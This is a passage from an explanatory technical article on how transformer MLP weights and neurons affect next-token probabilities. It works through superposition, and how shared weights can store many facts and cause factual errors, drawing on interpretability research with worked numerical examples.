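# How MLP weights shape a language model's next-token distribution, and how shared weights can cause factual errors

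## How does a transformer turn a prompt into a distribution over the next token?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Most current ones are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with alternating attention and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while MLP layers process each position separately. In the standard design, the MLP layers hold about two thirds of the weights in a block, and many researchers think they also hold much of what a model can recall about the world. A large model can reproduce far more facts than any of its MLP layers has neurons, so if the MLP layers store those facts, the facts must share weights. This sharing might be one reason models give false answers. Finding out takes some arithmetic, starting with how a model gets from a prompt,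 here "The capital of France is", to a prediction.

### From text to vectors and back

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A typical tokenizer splits this prompt into five tokens, one per word. Every token in the vocabulary has its own embedding, a vector of learned numbers. The vocabulary has many more tokens than an embedding has dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gives typical figures of more than fifty thousand tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions.

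From then on, each position carries a single vector, called the residual stream. Each attention and MLP layer computes an output from that vector and adds it back, so at any depth the residual stream is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

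At each position, an attention layer computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, then uses them to add a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions to the vector at that position. This is how information about "France" and "capital" can reach the position of "is", where the model predicts the next token.

The MLP layer then works on that position alone. In its plain form it computes

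MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

where x is the residual stream vector. Each row of W_in belongs to one neuron, and the dot product of that row with x measures how well x matches a pattern. The nonlinearity σ turns the result into the neuron's activation. With the ReLU function, for instance, σ(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so a neuron with a negative match contributes nothing. Each neuron also has a column in W_out, and the layer's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the layer out as exactly this sum over neurons. The nonlinearity is essential. Without it the two matrices would multiply out to one, and the layer could do nothing that a single matrix could not.

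Many recent models use a gated form instead:

MLP(x) = B((Ax) ⊙ σ(Gx))

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. G gives each neuron a gate value, A gives it a second number, and the neuron's activation is the product of the two. B takes the place of W_out. The factor from A can be negative, so a gated neuron can add its output vector on one prompt and subtract it on another, whereas a plain ReLU neuron can only add.

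After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream at "is" into scores. It has one vector u_t for every token t in the vocabulary, and the dot product ℓ_t = u_t · x is that token's logit. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

p_t = exp(ℓ_t) / Σ_s exp(ℓ_s)

Suppose only three tokens mattered, with invented logits of 10 for "Paris", 8 for "Lyon" and 7 for "London". Their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits. Adding 100 to all three logits would therefore leave the probabilities unchanged, while adding 4 to the logit for "London" alone would raise its probability to about 71%.

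The software running the model then picks a token from this distribution, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or a random draw (sampling). It appends the token to the prompt and runs the model again, in a loop called autoregressive generation. The probability of a complete answer is therefore the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it.

### Why a logit is a sum

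Every layer adds to the residual stream and the unembedding is linear, so the final score splits into separate contributions. In a model without normalisation, the logit of token t is

ℓ_t = u_t · (embedding) + Σ u_t · (attention outputs) + Σ u_t · (MLP outputs)

The embedding term is the direct path from the current token to the output. For the prompt about France, it depends only on "is". It can raise the probability of words that often follow "is", such as "a" or "not", but it carries no information about France. Elhage and colleagues note that the direct path can only affect the statistics of token pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The information that singles out "Paris" must therefore come from the attention and MLP terms.

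*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) computes this sum for a trained transformer with one block, 256 residual dimensions, 1,024 neurons and no normalisation. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly ranks "E" first, even though the direct path contributes most to "Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". "E" ranks first because it gets a fairly high score from all three paths. An MLP layer can therefore push strongly towards a wrong token without causing an error, because the other paths may outweigh it.

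The split counts only what each layer adds to the logits directly. In deeper models, a middle MLP layer also changes the input of every later layer, and those effects are counted in the later layers' terms. The last MLP layer has no later layers to affect, so multiplying its output weights by the unembedding gives the effect of each neuron's activation on every token's logit. A neuron can then be interpreted by the tokens whose logits it raises or lowers.

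Most models in practical use normalise the vector before each layer and again before the unembedding. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, does not subtract the mean, and divides by the root mean square instead. The mean subtraction and the learned scale and offset can be folded into the neighbouring matrices, but the division cannot, because the divisor depends on the whole vector and hence on every contribution to it.

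For a final RMSNorm with divisor s, and with the learned scale folded into u_t, the logit becomes

ℓ_t = (1/s) × (the same sum as before)

The same s divides every token's logit, so changing s alters the probabilities but not the order of the tokens. LayerNorm's offset is an exception, because it adds a constant to each token's logit that s does not divide, so the order can change. If s doubles, a lead of 2 logits shrinks to 1, and the odds of the top token against the runner-up fall from 7.4 to 2.7. A layer that adds a long vector therefore weakens the other layers' contributions by increasing s, even if the vector favours no particular token. Normalisation deeper in the network can have larger effects, because it rescales a later layer's input and so can change what that layer adds.

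### Three things called "superposition"

Researchers usually discuss shared storage under the name superposition. The word covers three different situations, and they do not always occur together.

Its current use goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) asked how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They credit earlier speculation in interpretability research and the older mathematics of compressed sensing. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations. For example, Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet has a Golden Gate Bridge feature that is active when the bridge is mentioned in any of several languages or shown in a picture (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*).

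Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. Three features still fit if they overlap, for example as a triangle:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

All three vectors have length 1, and the dot product, or overlap, of any two is −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, the activation vector is f₁, and its dot products with the three vectors are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers the feature exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU recovers the right features at half their strength. If all three are active, the vectors sum to zero and no feature is recovered.

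Positive overlaps cause worse errors. If the three directions are at 0, 60 and 120 degrees instead, neighbours overlap by +1/2. When the two outer features are active, their sum is exactly the middle vector. The absent middle feature then gets a reading of 1, while the two active features get 1/2 each.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress and reconstruct artificial inputs, and found that this kind of packing depends on how rarely the features are active. When the features were dense, a network with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. A purely linear network never packed features this way, because without the ReLU the overlaps add more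 error than storing the extra features removes. The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Liu and colleagues later measured the overlaps between unembedding vectors in four open model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia). The mean squared overlap was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, as it is for random unit vectors. At 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap would be about 1/64, much smaller than the triangle's 1/2, but each token has tens of thousands of such overlaps. This is good evidence that token vectors are crowded, though it does not show how an MLP layer stores facts.

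Weight superposition concerns the connections between features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats the same toy network as a circuit that should copy each feature to itself. The effective connection between two features, called a virtual weight, is their dot product. Ideally it would be 1 from a feature to itself and 0 between different features, but in the triangle it is −1/2 between different features. Training cannot fix these weights one at a time. Turning f₂ to (0, 1) makes its dot product with f₁ zero but changes its dot product with f₃ from −0.5 to −0.87. The tiny transformer that Turner and colleagues trained has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs, so these weights cannot all vary independently.

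The remaining sense is the one closest to the storage of facts: many facts summed into one weight matrix. Let a key vector k_i stand for a question, such as the capital of France, and a value vector v_i for its answer. The matrix

M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ

is a simple associative memory, a set of weights that returns a stored value when it meets the matching key. Every entry of M is a sum over all N facts. Even so, if the keys are perpendicular and have length 1, multiplying M by k₁ returns v₁ exactly. The keys (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are an example, where both facts generally contribute to every entry and neither disturbs the other.

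Features can also interfere with one another without sharing weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) treats the toy network's matrix as a sum with one part per feature, where each part is zero outside its own column. No two features share a weight in that matrix, but their activation vectors overlap. Evidence of interference is therefore not evidence of shared weights, or vice versa.

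Even the sum is a simplification. Olah and colleagues describe two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension, where the network has to multiply both by 2. A single weight of 2 is enough for both, although adding the two requirements would give 4. They suspect that weights in trained networks often combine in similar non-additive ways, so results about M need to be checked on trained networks rather than only hand-built ones.

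### What counts as a factual error

A factual error is a false answer to a question of fact, even if the answer matches the training text. An unexpected token is not necessarily an error. For example, a model might rank "the" first after "The capital of France is" and go on to write "the city of Paris".

In the simplest kind of factual error, a wrong answer has the highest logit. The decoding margin is the correct answer's logit minus a competitor's, so it is negative when the competitor's logit is higher. In the invented example, the margin of "Paris" over "London" was 10 − 7 = 3, and adding 4 to the logit for "London" reduced it to −1. Greedy decoding would then give the wrong capital every time.

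Sampling can produce a false answer even when the model ranks the correct token first. With the original numbers, "Paris" is well ahead, but about one draw in nine would still be "Lyon". Repeating the question would expose this, because most runs would give the correct answer.

A false statement can also result from a mistake earlier in the text. Once "Lyon" is in the text, it is part of the input from which the model computes every later token, and "the seat of the French parliament" may well be the most likely continuation. A reader would count two false statements, but the second may not be evidence of how the model stores the parliament's location, since the model might answer correctly if asked about it in a new prompt.

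Overlap in the weights most directly affects the margin between the correct token and the alternatives. By narrowing that margin, it can make sampling a wrong token more likely even when the correct token remains the most probable. It is harder to explain when shared storage makes a wrong token the most probable one.

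## How do one neuron's weights change the probability of each token?

A neuron's output vector stays the same after training, but its effect on the next token varies from prompt to prompt, depending on how active the neuron is and which tokens were already likely. The effect is simplest for a neuron in the last MLP layer, because no later layer can alter its contribution.

### From an output vector to a change in probability

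Let h be the neuron's activation and w its output vector, which is its column in W_out. The neuron adds hw to the residual stream, and therefore adds

a_t = h (w · u_t)

to the logit of each token t. A final normalisation would divide this by s, which for the moment can count as a constant.

Let p be the distribution the model would give without this neuron. Adding a_t to a logit multiplies that token's share by exp(a_t), and softmax then rescales all the shares so that they sum to 1. The new distribution is

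p′_t = p_t exp(a_t) / E_p[exp(a)]

where E_p is an average over the vocabulary in which each token counts in proportion to its probability under p. If every a_t is small, exp(a_t) is close to 1 + a_t, and the change in probability is approximately

p′_t − p_t ≈ p_t (a_t − E_p[a])

So a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. It can lose probability even if the neuron doesn't change its logit.

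Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and a neuron adds 1 to the logit of the second. The average E_p[a] is then 0.3, and the formulas give these results:

| Token | Before | Added to logit | After (exact) | After (first-order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0 | 0.330 | 0.350 |
| B | 0.300 | 1 | 0.538 | 0.510 |
| C | 0.150 | 0 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| D | 0.050 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.035 |

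Token B overtakes A, although the neuron did nothing to A's logit.

A single number for the size of the whole change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p_t / p′_t) under p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Substituting the formula for p′ gives

KL(p ‖ p′) = log E_p[exp(a)] − E_p[a] ≈ ½ Var_p(a)

where the approximation again holds for small a. In the example the exact value is 0.116 and half the variance is 0.105. A neuron that adds the same amount to every logit has zero variance and therefore no effect, however long its output vector is. (Fisher effectiveness, a measure for virtual weights, builds on the same idea.)

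If a neuron adds c to the logit of only one token, with probability p, the variance is c²p(1 − p). This is largest when p is one half and very small when the token is unlikely. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001. The token's probability rises twentyfold, but only to 0.002, and the KL divergence is 0.0016. That is about 70 times smaller than in the first example, although the neuron added three times as much. The first-order formula underestimates this rise, predicting a probability of 0.0004, because it replaces exp(3), which is about 20, with 1 + 3.

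A large weight that favors a token can have almost no effect on its probability for one prompt, but make it the most likely token for another prompt where it was already a close second. If the token starts with a probability of about 0.01%, the neuron would have to add about 9.2 to its logit to raise that probability to 50%.

Few neurons have a large effect alone, but their contributions to each logit add up, so neurons that look negligible individually can matter a good deal together if they favour the same tokens. If ten neurons all add the same small amounts to the same tokens, the variance of their combined contribution across tokens is a hundred times that of one neuron. If their contributions are equally large but uncorrelated, it is only ten times that of one neuron.

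### Neurons as keys and values

The products w · u_t for all tokens make up the neuron's vocabulary projection. They depend only on the weights, so researchers can list the tokens a neuron favours without running the model. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, made this a standard way to interpret MLP layers. They call a neuron's row of W_in its key and its column of W_out its value. The key determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the value determines which tokens it then promotes. Each key and value here belongs to a single neuron, whereas each key in the associative memory M belonged to a fact. The key-value interpretation does not require each fact to have its own neuron.

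To find out what the keys match, the researchers sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they found the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, more of the patterns were about meaning. For example, one neuron responded to passages about TV shows.

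The evidence for the values was weaker. For every neuron, Geva and colleagues compared the top token of the vocabulary projection with the token that followed the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose, but only to 3.5%. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the upper layers clearly contain some predictive information. The test was also strict, since it required one exact word out of about 270,000, but the top token of a typical neuron is still a poor guide to what comes next.

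One reason is that the layer's output is a sum over many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) looked beyond the top token. Annotators read the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each of 160 neurons in the Wikipedia model and 120 in GPT-2, and marked any group of at least four that shared a theme. One GPT-2 neuron had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" near the top. Annotators also found themes for random vectors, but those themes covered less than half as large a share of the tokens. In the Wikipedia model, 55% of the neurons' tokens belonged to a theme, compared with 23% for random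 vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%.

The same team studied how tokens reach or lose first place in the ranking. They projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary before and after each MLP layer of a larger GPT-2 and examined the ten neurons with the largest outputs. When the model's eventual prediction moved into first place, these neurons added 1.3 to its logit on average, and the strongest of them added 8.5. When a token fell from first place, the average contribution to its logit was only 0.1. Most such tokens fell because the layer raised their competitors, as happened to token A in the example above. A factual error can therefore occur without any neuron lowering the right answer's score.

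Geva and colleagues also changed the text that GPT-2 wrote by fixing the activations of ten neurons at 3. They picked neurons whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank". On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, as its perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. This is better evidence than the annotations, because the researchers chose the neurons from their projections and then saw the expected change in the output. However, the experiment concerns the general tone of a text, and does not show that a particular fact can be read from a particular neuron.

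The key-value reading is still in use, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

### Splitting a neuron into several directions

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns, so its top tokens may show only some of what it does. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to separate these patterns with ROTATE, a method that finds directions using only the weights.

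ROTATE looks for directions that single out a few tokens. Its criterion is the kurtosis of the scores z_t = w · u_t:

Kurt(z) = E[((z_t − μ)/σ)⁴] − 3

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and every token counts equally. Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 0. If a vector gave 50 out of 50,000 tokens a score of 1 and all the others 0, its kurtosis would be about 995. If half of the tokens got a 1, it would be −2.

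Some evidence links high kurtosis to a clear meaning. Earlier research had identified neurons in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B that each promote a single concept. Avrahamy and colleagues found that the median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. They also found that the kurtosis of neurons in a later OLMo model started near zero and rose sharply early in training, most of all in the middle and final layers, so high kurtosis is learned.

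The method works on one weight vector w at a time. It starts from a random vector g and forms the matrix

R = I − 2ggᵀ / ‖g‖²

which reflects w into a new vector c = Rw of the same length. Gradient descent then adjusts g to minimise

−λ log(1 + Kurt(c)) + 1 − cos(c, w)

where Kurt(c) is the kurtosis of the scores c · u_t. The first term favours vectors that single out a few tokens. The second keeps c close to the original vector, since otherwise the search could settle on any direction with high kurtosis, whether or not it had anything to do with the neuron. The result is a "vocabulary channel". ROTATE then masks the tokens that stood out in this channel and searches again from a new random start, 50 times in all. The masking is essential. Without it, the search kept returning to the same direction, and 20 rounds accounted for 19% of the length of the original vector instead of 78%.

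One of the neurons they examined, in layer 18 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, is gated, so its activation can be negative. On computer code with minus signs and comparisons, the activation is positive and the neuron promotes words such as "negative" and "positive". On phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", the activation is negative, which reverses the sign of every a_t. The neuron then promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait", which are at the bottom of its channels' rankings, so someone who read only the highest-scoring tokens would miss this behaviour.

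To test ROTATE's channels more widely, the researchers sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A language model described each channel from its top tokens and some example texts, then wrote 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the layer. For comparison, the researchers described the same neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's activations into interpretable parts. Of these descriptions, 33% to 49% passed, as did 17% to 25% of random descriptions. ROTATE clearly did better than the sparse autoencoders, but more than half of its channels in Gemma still failed.

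These scores concern what activates a neuron. To study its output, Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel at a time from the neuron's output vector, put what remained into the model in place of a word in a short prompt, and looked at the text the model produced. A channel's own tokens appeared 87% to 90% less often when that channel was removed, and 14% to 24% more often on average, with wide variation, when a different channel was removed. This shows that the channels carry separable information about tokens, but the setting is artificial, and the experiment did not measure how token probabilities change when the neuron is active on ordinary text.

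The output channels cannot act separately in ordinary text, because an active neuron adds the whole of hw. The change in each logit is still h(w · u_t), however w is divided. Kurtosis also counts every token equally, while the effect on a prediction depends on the probabilities p. A neuron's effect on the logits can be concentrated on a few tokens and still barely change the prediction if none of those tokens is likely on that prompt. ROTATE is therefore more useful for working out what a neuron responds to than for predicting how much it will change an answer.

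### Neurons that act on the whole distribution

Some neurons have a large effect even though their vocabulary projections are uninformative. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how this works for entropy neurons, which earlier researchers had discovered in GPT-2. These neurons are in the last layer and have unusually long output vectors, but they change all the logits by nearly the same amount.

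Entropy neurons affect the distribution mainly through the final normalisation. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, but the unembedding is almost zero in about a dozen directions, so a vector pointing in one of those directions has almost no dot product with any u_t. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. They therefore add almost nothing to the logits directly, but they make the residual vector longer, which increases the divisor s and flattens the distribution.

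If an entropy neuron doubled s, the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) would become roughly (0.38, 0.29, 0.21, 0.12). Greedy decoding would still choose the top token, but sampling would choose a different token 62% of the time instead of 50%.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the test while holding the divisor at its original value. In GPT-2 Small, holding the divisor fixed made a large difference for the six entropy neurons but no significant difference for 100 random neurons. The team also found entropy neurons in Llama 2 7B, Phi-2, Pythia and Gemma. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, and about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

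Entropy neurons seem to protect against confident mistakes. In one text, GPT-2 Small wrongly expected "otherapy" to follow "Mes", and an active entropy neuron lowered the probability of that continuation. The same neuron also made correct predictions slightly less confident. Its effect was strongest on repeated text. When the researchers repeated a 100-token passage and held the neuron's activation down to its earlier average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%.

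Token-frequency neurons, which the same researchers were the first to describe, do change the order of the tokens. They raise or lower each logit in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token occurs in the training text. If f_t is that frequency and c is the strength of the effect, then a_t = c log f_t, up to a constant that softmax cancels, and

p′_t ∝ p_t f_t^c

If the correct answer is a hundred times rarer than a false one, then with c = 0.5 the odds shift by a factor of ten towards the false answer, and the decoding margin falls by 2.3. A push towards common tokens could therefore turn a correct answer into a factual error even if no stored facts overlap.

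It is less clear whether this happens in practice. One such neuron in Pythia 410M moves the model's predictions closer to the token frequencies in the training text, but it does so by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. The model apparently predicts common tokens too often on average, and this neuron corrects for that. Stolfo and colleagues studied next-token prediction on general text and left question answering to later research, so they did not measure how often these neurons change a factual answer.

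Geva and colleagues had already found something similar in their 2022 experiments, where 1.7% of GPT-2's output vectors had extreme effects on the logits. Some of these vectors promoted common words, and others, in the upper layers, promoted tokens that were generally very unlikely. The researchers suggest that the vectors that promote unlikely tokens don't change the model's prediction. That fits the arithmetic above, in which an unlikely token stayed unlikely after a neuron added 3 to its logit.

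### Where the vocabulary projection fails

Entropy neurons show that normalisation can make a projection misleading even in the last layer. In earlier layers there are two further problems.

Vectors in early layers may not use the same directions for the same tokens as the unembedding does. Geva and colleagues suggested this in 2020 as a possible reason for the near-zero agreement in layers 1 to 10. In their later study, however, annotators found themes among the top tokens in every layer. Both results can hold, because a list of related words may reveal the topic a neuron deals with even if the neuron does not make those words more likely to come next. Models also differ. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and its unembedding, so a projection can recover tokens even in layer 4, where the residual stream is still close to the input. But a neuron near the input that matches the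 word "until" may just be detecting that "until" is in the text.

The more serious problem is that later layers respond to what an early neuron adds. For a small contribution at the final position, with the final normalisation held constant, the total change in a token's logit is

a_t ≈ h u_t · (w + Jw)

where J is a matrix that describes how the summed outputs of all later layers change when their input changes slightly. The vocabulary projection gives only the first term. In the last layer J is zero and nothing is missing, but in a middle layer the second term can be larger than the first.

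For example, suppose w is perpendicular to the unembedding vectors of "Paris" and "London", so the projection gives both a score of zero. If w matches the input weights of a neuron in a later layer, it could still raise that neuron's activation by 2. If each unit of that activation adds 1.5 to the logit for "London", the first neuron indirectly adds 3 to that logit, which the projection doesn't show.

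Attention makes a neuron's vocabulary projection an even less reliable guide to its effect on the answer. In "The capital of France is", a neuron active at "France" can affect the answer only through a later attention layer. Its vocabulary projection indicates at best which tokens it promotes directly after "France", rather than after "is".

Stolfo and colleagues restricted their study to the last MLP layer for this reason. Measuring the total effect of any other neuron requires running the model twice, once with the neuron's original activation and once with an altered one, and comparing the two output distributions. The difference includes the effects of normalisation and every later layer, but it applies only to the prompts tested and does not show which path through the network produced the change.

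## How can the same MLP weights store more facts than there are neurons?

The two facts in the first section's matrix M shared every entry without disturbing each other because their keys were perpendicular. But d dimensions have room for only d perpendicular keys. Storing more than d facts requires keys that overlap, and the number of facts that fit depends on how much the overlaps disturb the answers.

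### One matrix with overlapping keys

For F facts, where fact j has the key k_j and its answer f(j) has the value vector v_f(j), the associative memory is the matrix

W = Σ_j v_f(j) k_jᵀ

If all keys have length 1, multiplying W by the key of fact i gives

W k_i = v_f(i) + Σ_{j≠i} (k_j · k_i) v_f(j)

The first term is the value being retrieved. The remaining sum is cross-talk, which includes every other stored value in proportion to the overlap between its key and the query.

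Cross-talk can strengthen the right answer. Suppose three keys are at 120 degrees to one another, like the triangle in the first section, and each key's value is the same vector as the key. Querying k₁ returns k₁ − ½k₂ − ½k₃. The three vectors sum to zero, so the cross-talk terms add up to ½k₁ and the output is 1.5k₁. The scores of the three answers are 1.5, −0.75 and −0.75, so a matrix on two dimensions has stored three facts.

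With many facts, the overlaps between keys and between values are closer to those of random vectors, about 1/√d with either sign. Each of the other facts therefore changes a competitor's score by about 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d, and F such changes with random signs add up to about √F/d. In 1,000 dimensions, the typical cross-talk is 0.1 for 10,000 facts and about 1 for a million, which is as large as the right answer's score. The limit on the number of facts is therefore closer to d², the number of entries in the matrix, than to d.

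Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved a version of this for random vectors in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. With high probability, W gives the right answer for every key if d² exceeds F times some power of log F. The log factor appears because the right answer must score higher than every wrong answer, and the largest of many random disturbances is bigger than a typical one.

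The proof assumes that no two facts have the same answer. If half of all keys had the answer "Paris", each would add its full key overlap of about 1/√d to the score for "Paris", instead of 1/d. The cross-talk would then grow like √(F/d), and the capacity could fall to about d, as Nichani and colleagues note. This is a serious restriction for a purely linear memory, since thousands of people were born in Paris.

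### Why the nonlinearity matters

A linear memory also has trouble when an answer depends on a combination of two inputs. Suppose attention delivers the sum of a person vector and a relation vector. Anna was born in Paris and died in London, while Ben was born in London and died in Paris.

A matrix applied to a sum gives the sum of its outputs, so the margin of "Paris" over "London" is a number for the person plus a number for the relation. Call these numbers a (Anna), b (Ben), p (place of birth) and q (place of death). The four facts require

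a + p > 0, b + q > 0, a + q < 0, b + p < 0

The first two inequalities imply that a + b + p + q is positive, but the last two imply that it is negative, so no matrix can store these four facts in this form, however many dimensions it has.

Some pairs of subject and relation don't cause this problem. "France" could raise the scores of all answers about France, and "capital" could raise the scores of all capitals. Only "Paris" would then get both contributions. Nichani and colleagues use this approach to store facts in attention weights without an MLP, assuming that different relations never share an answer.

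A ReLU neuron can detect when two features occur together. If x and y are each 1 when a feature is present and 0 otherwise, ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are present. For example, one neuron could detect "Anna" together with "place of birth", and its output vector could make "Paris" a more likely next token. But if each combination needed its own neuron, the MLP could not store more facts than it has neurons.

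Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how to avoid this limit. Their task, Universal-AND, has n yes-or-no inputs, of which only a few are active at once. The neurons must encode, for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of inputs, whether both are active. In their solution, each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it becomes active when at least two inputs in its subset are active. To read out a pair, one averages the neurons whose subsets contain both inputs.

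Say 20 neurons read both "Anna" and "place of birth". When only these two inputs are active, all 20 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If "Ben" and "place of death" are active instead, and only one of the 20 neurons reads both, the average is 1/20 instead of 0. If "Anna" and "place of death" are active, every one of the 20 that also reads "place of death" wrongly outputs 1. The errors stay small if few inputs are active at once and the subsets rarely share three or more inputs.

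To keep every error below ε, the construction needs on the order of log⁸ n / ε² neurons, which grows far more slowly than the number of pairs. If the inputs overlap, as features in a residual stream do, it needs about √n neurons, times logarithmic factors. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same two growth rates.

These results apply to very large n. For 1,000 inputs, log⁸ n (using natural logarithms) is about 5 million, which is more than the roughly 500,000 pairs. For a million inputs, it is about 1.3 billion, compared with about 500 billion pairs. The savings may therefore not appear at small sizes, though these numbers are only a rough guide because the theorem leaves out constant factors.

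The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist. To find out what training produces, Newgas (2025, *Compressed Computation*) trained small networks on Universal-AND, with 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, three of which were active at a time. The networks learned the task, but their solution differed from the theorem's. Each neuron received every input through one of two weights, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

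For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups: both weights positive (A), only the first positive (B₁), only the second positive (B₂), or both negative (C). The formula 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂), where each letter stands for the average output of a group, detects whether both inputs are on. Suppose every neuron has a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs are active. If both inputs are on, group A outputs 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25, each B group outputs 0.05, and C outputs 0, so the result is 0.6. If one input is on, A and one of the B groups both output 0.15 and the other groups output 0, so the result is 0. If neither is on, all four groups output 0.05 and the result is again 0. Other active inputs add noise, which averaging over many neurons reduces.

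Even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own, training spread every pair over all of them. Ordinary training can therefore produce shared neurons without a shortage of neurons. This solution depended on sparse inputs. With ten or more inputs active at once, the networks began to learn cruder solutions, such as roughly adding the two inputs in a pair. Newgas gave the networks about ten million readout weights, so this experiment does not show how many facts fit when weights are scarce.

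### How many facts fit into the weights

A counting argument sets a limit that no arrangement of weights can beat. If each of F keys can have any of V answers, there are V^F possible sets of facts. A layer with P weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings, and every set of facts needs a different one. Therefore

bP ≥ F log₂ V

Storing a million facts, each with 50,000 possible answers, takes 15.6 million bits, or roughly a million 16-bit weights. The storage limit depends on the total number of bits in the weights, not on the number of neurons.

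For an MLP with m neurons and d dimensions, Nichani and colleagues proved a capacity of about md, again up to powers of log F. In their construction, the neurons have random input weights, and the output weights are sums over all the facts. With enough neurons, the output for key k_i is approximately

Σ_j (k_j · k_i)^r v_f(j)

for some power r. The overlap of the right key with itself remains 1, but with r = 2 an overlap of 0.1 with another key shrinks to 0.01. This is how a nonlinearity makes room for more facts. A finite number of neurons only approximates the formula, which is why the capacity still depends on m.

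The researchers also trained linear and MLP memories to match each key to its own value, and looked for the largest set of facts each could store with at least 99% accuracy. In both cases, the number of weights needed grew roughly as F log F, so the trained memories followed the counting limit more closely than the proof guarantees. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, calculate that the proven guarantee for the MLP requires F log¹² F weights.

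Dugan and colleagues designed a construction to use fewer weights and to work for vectors that are not random. An encoder turns each key into a short code for its answer, and a decoder matrix expands the code into a full output vector. The code can be short because a random projection onto relatively few dimensions roughly preserves the dot products between many vectors. The encoder's weights are found by solving a system of linear equations for each number in the code, with one equation per fact, so each number needs about as many weights as there are facts. The code needs about log V numbers, so the total is about F log V weights.

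How long the code must be also depends on how easily the answers can be told apart. Dugan and colleagues measure this with the decodability

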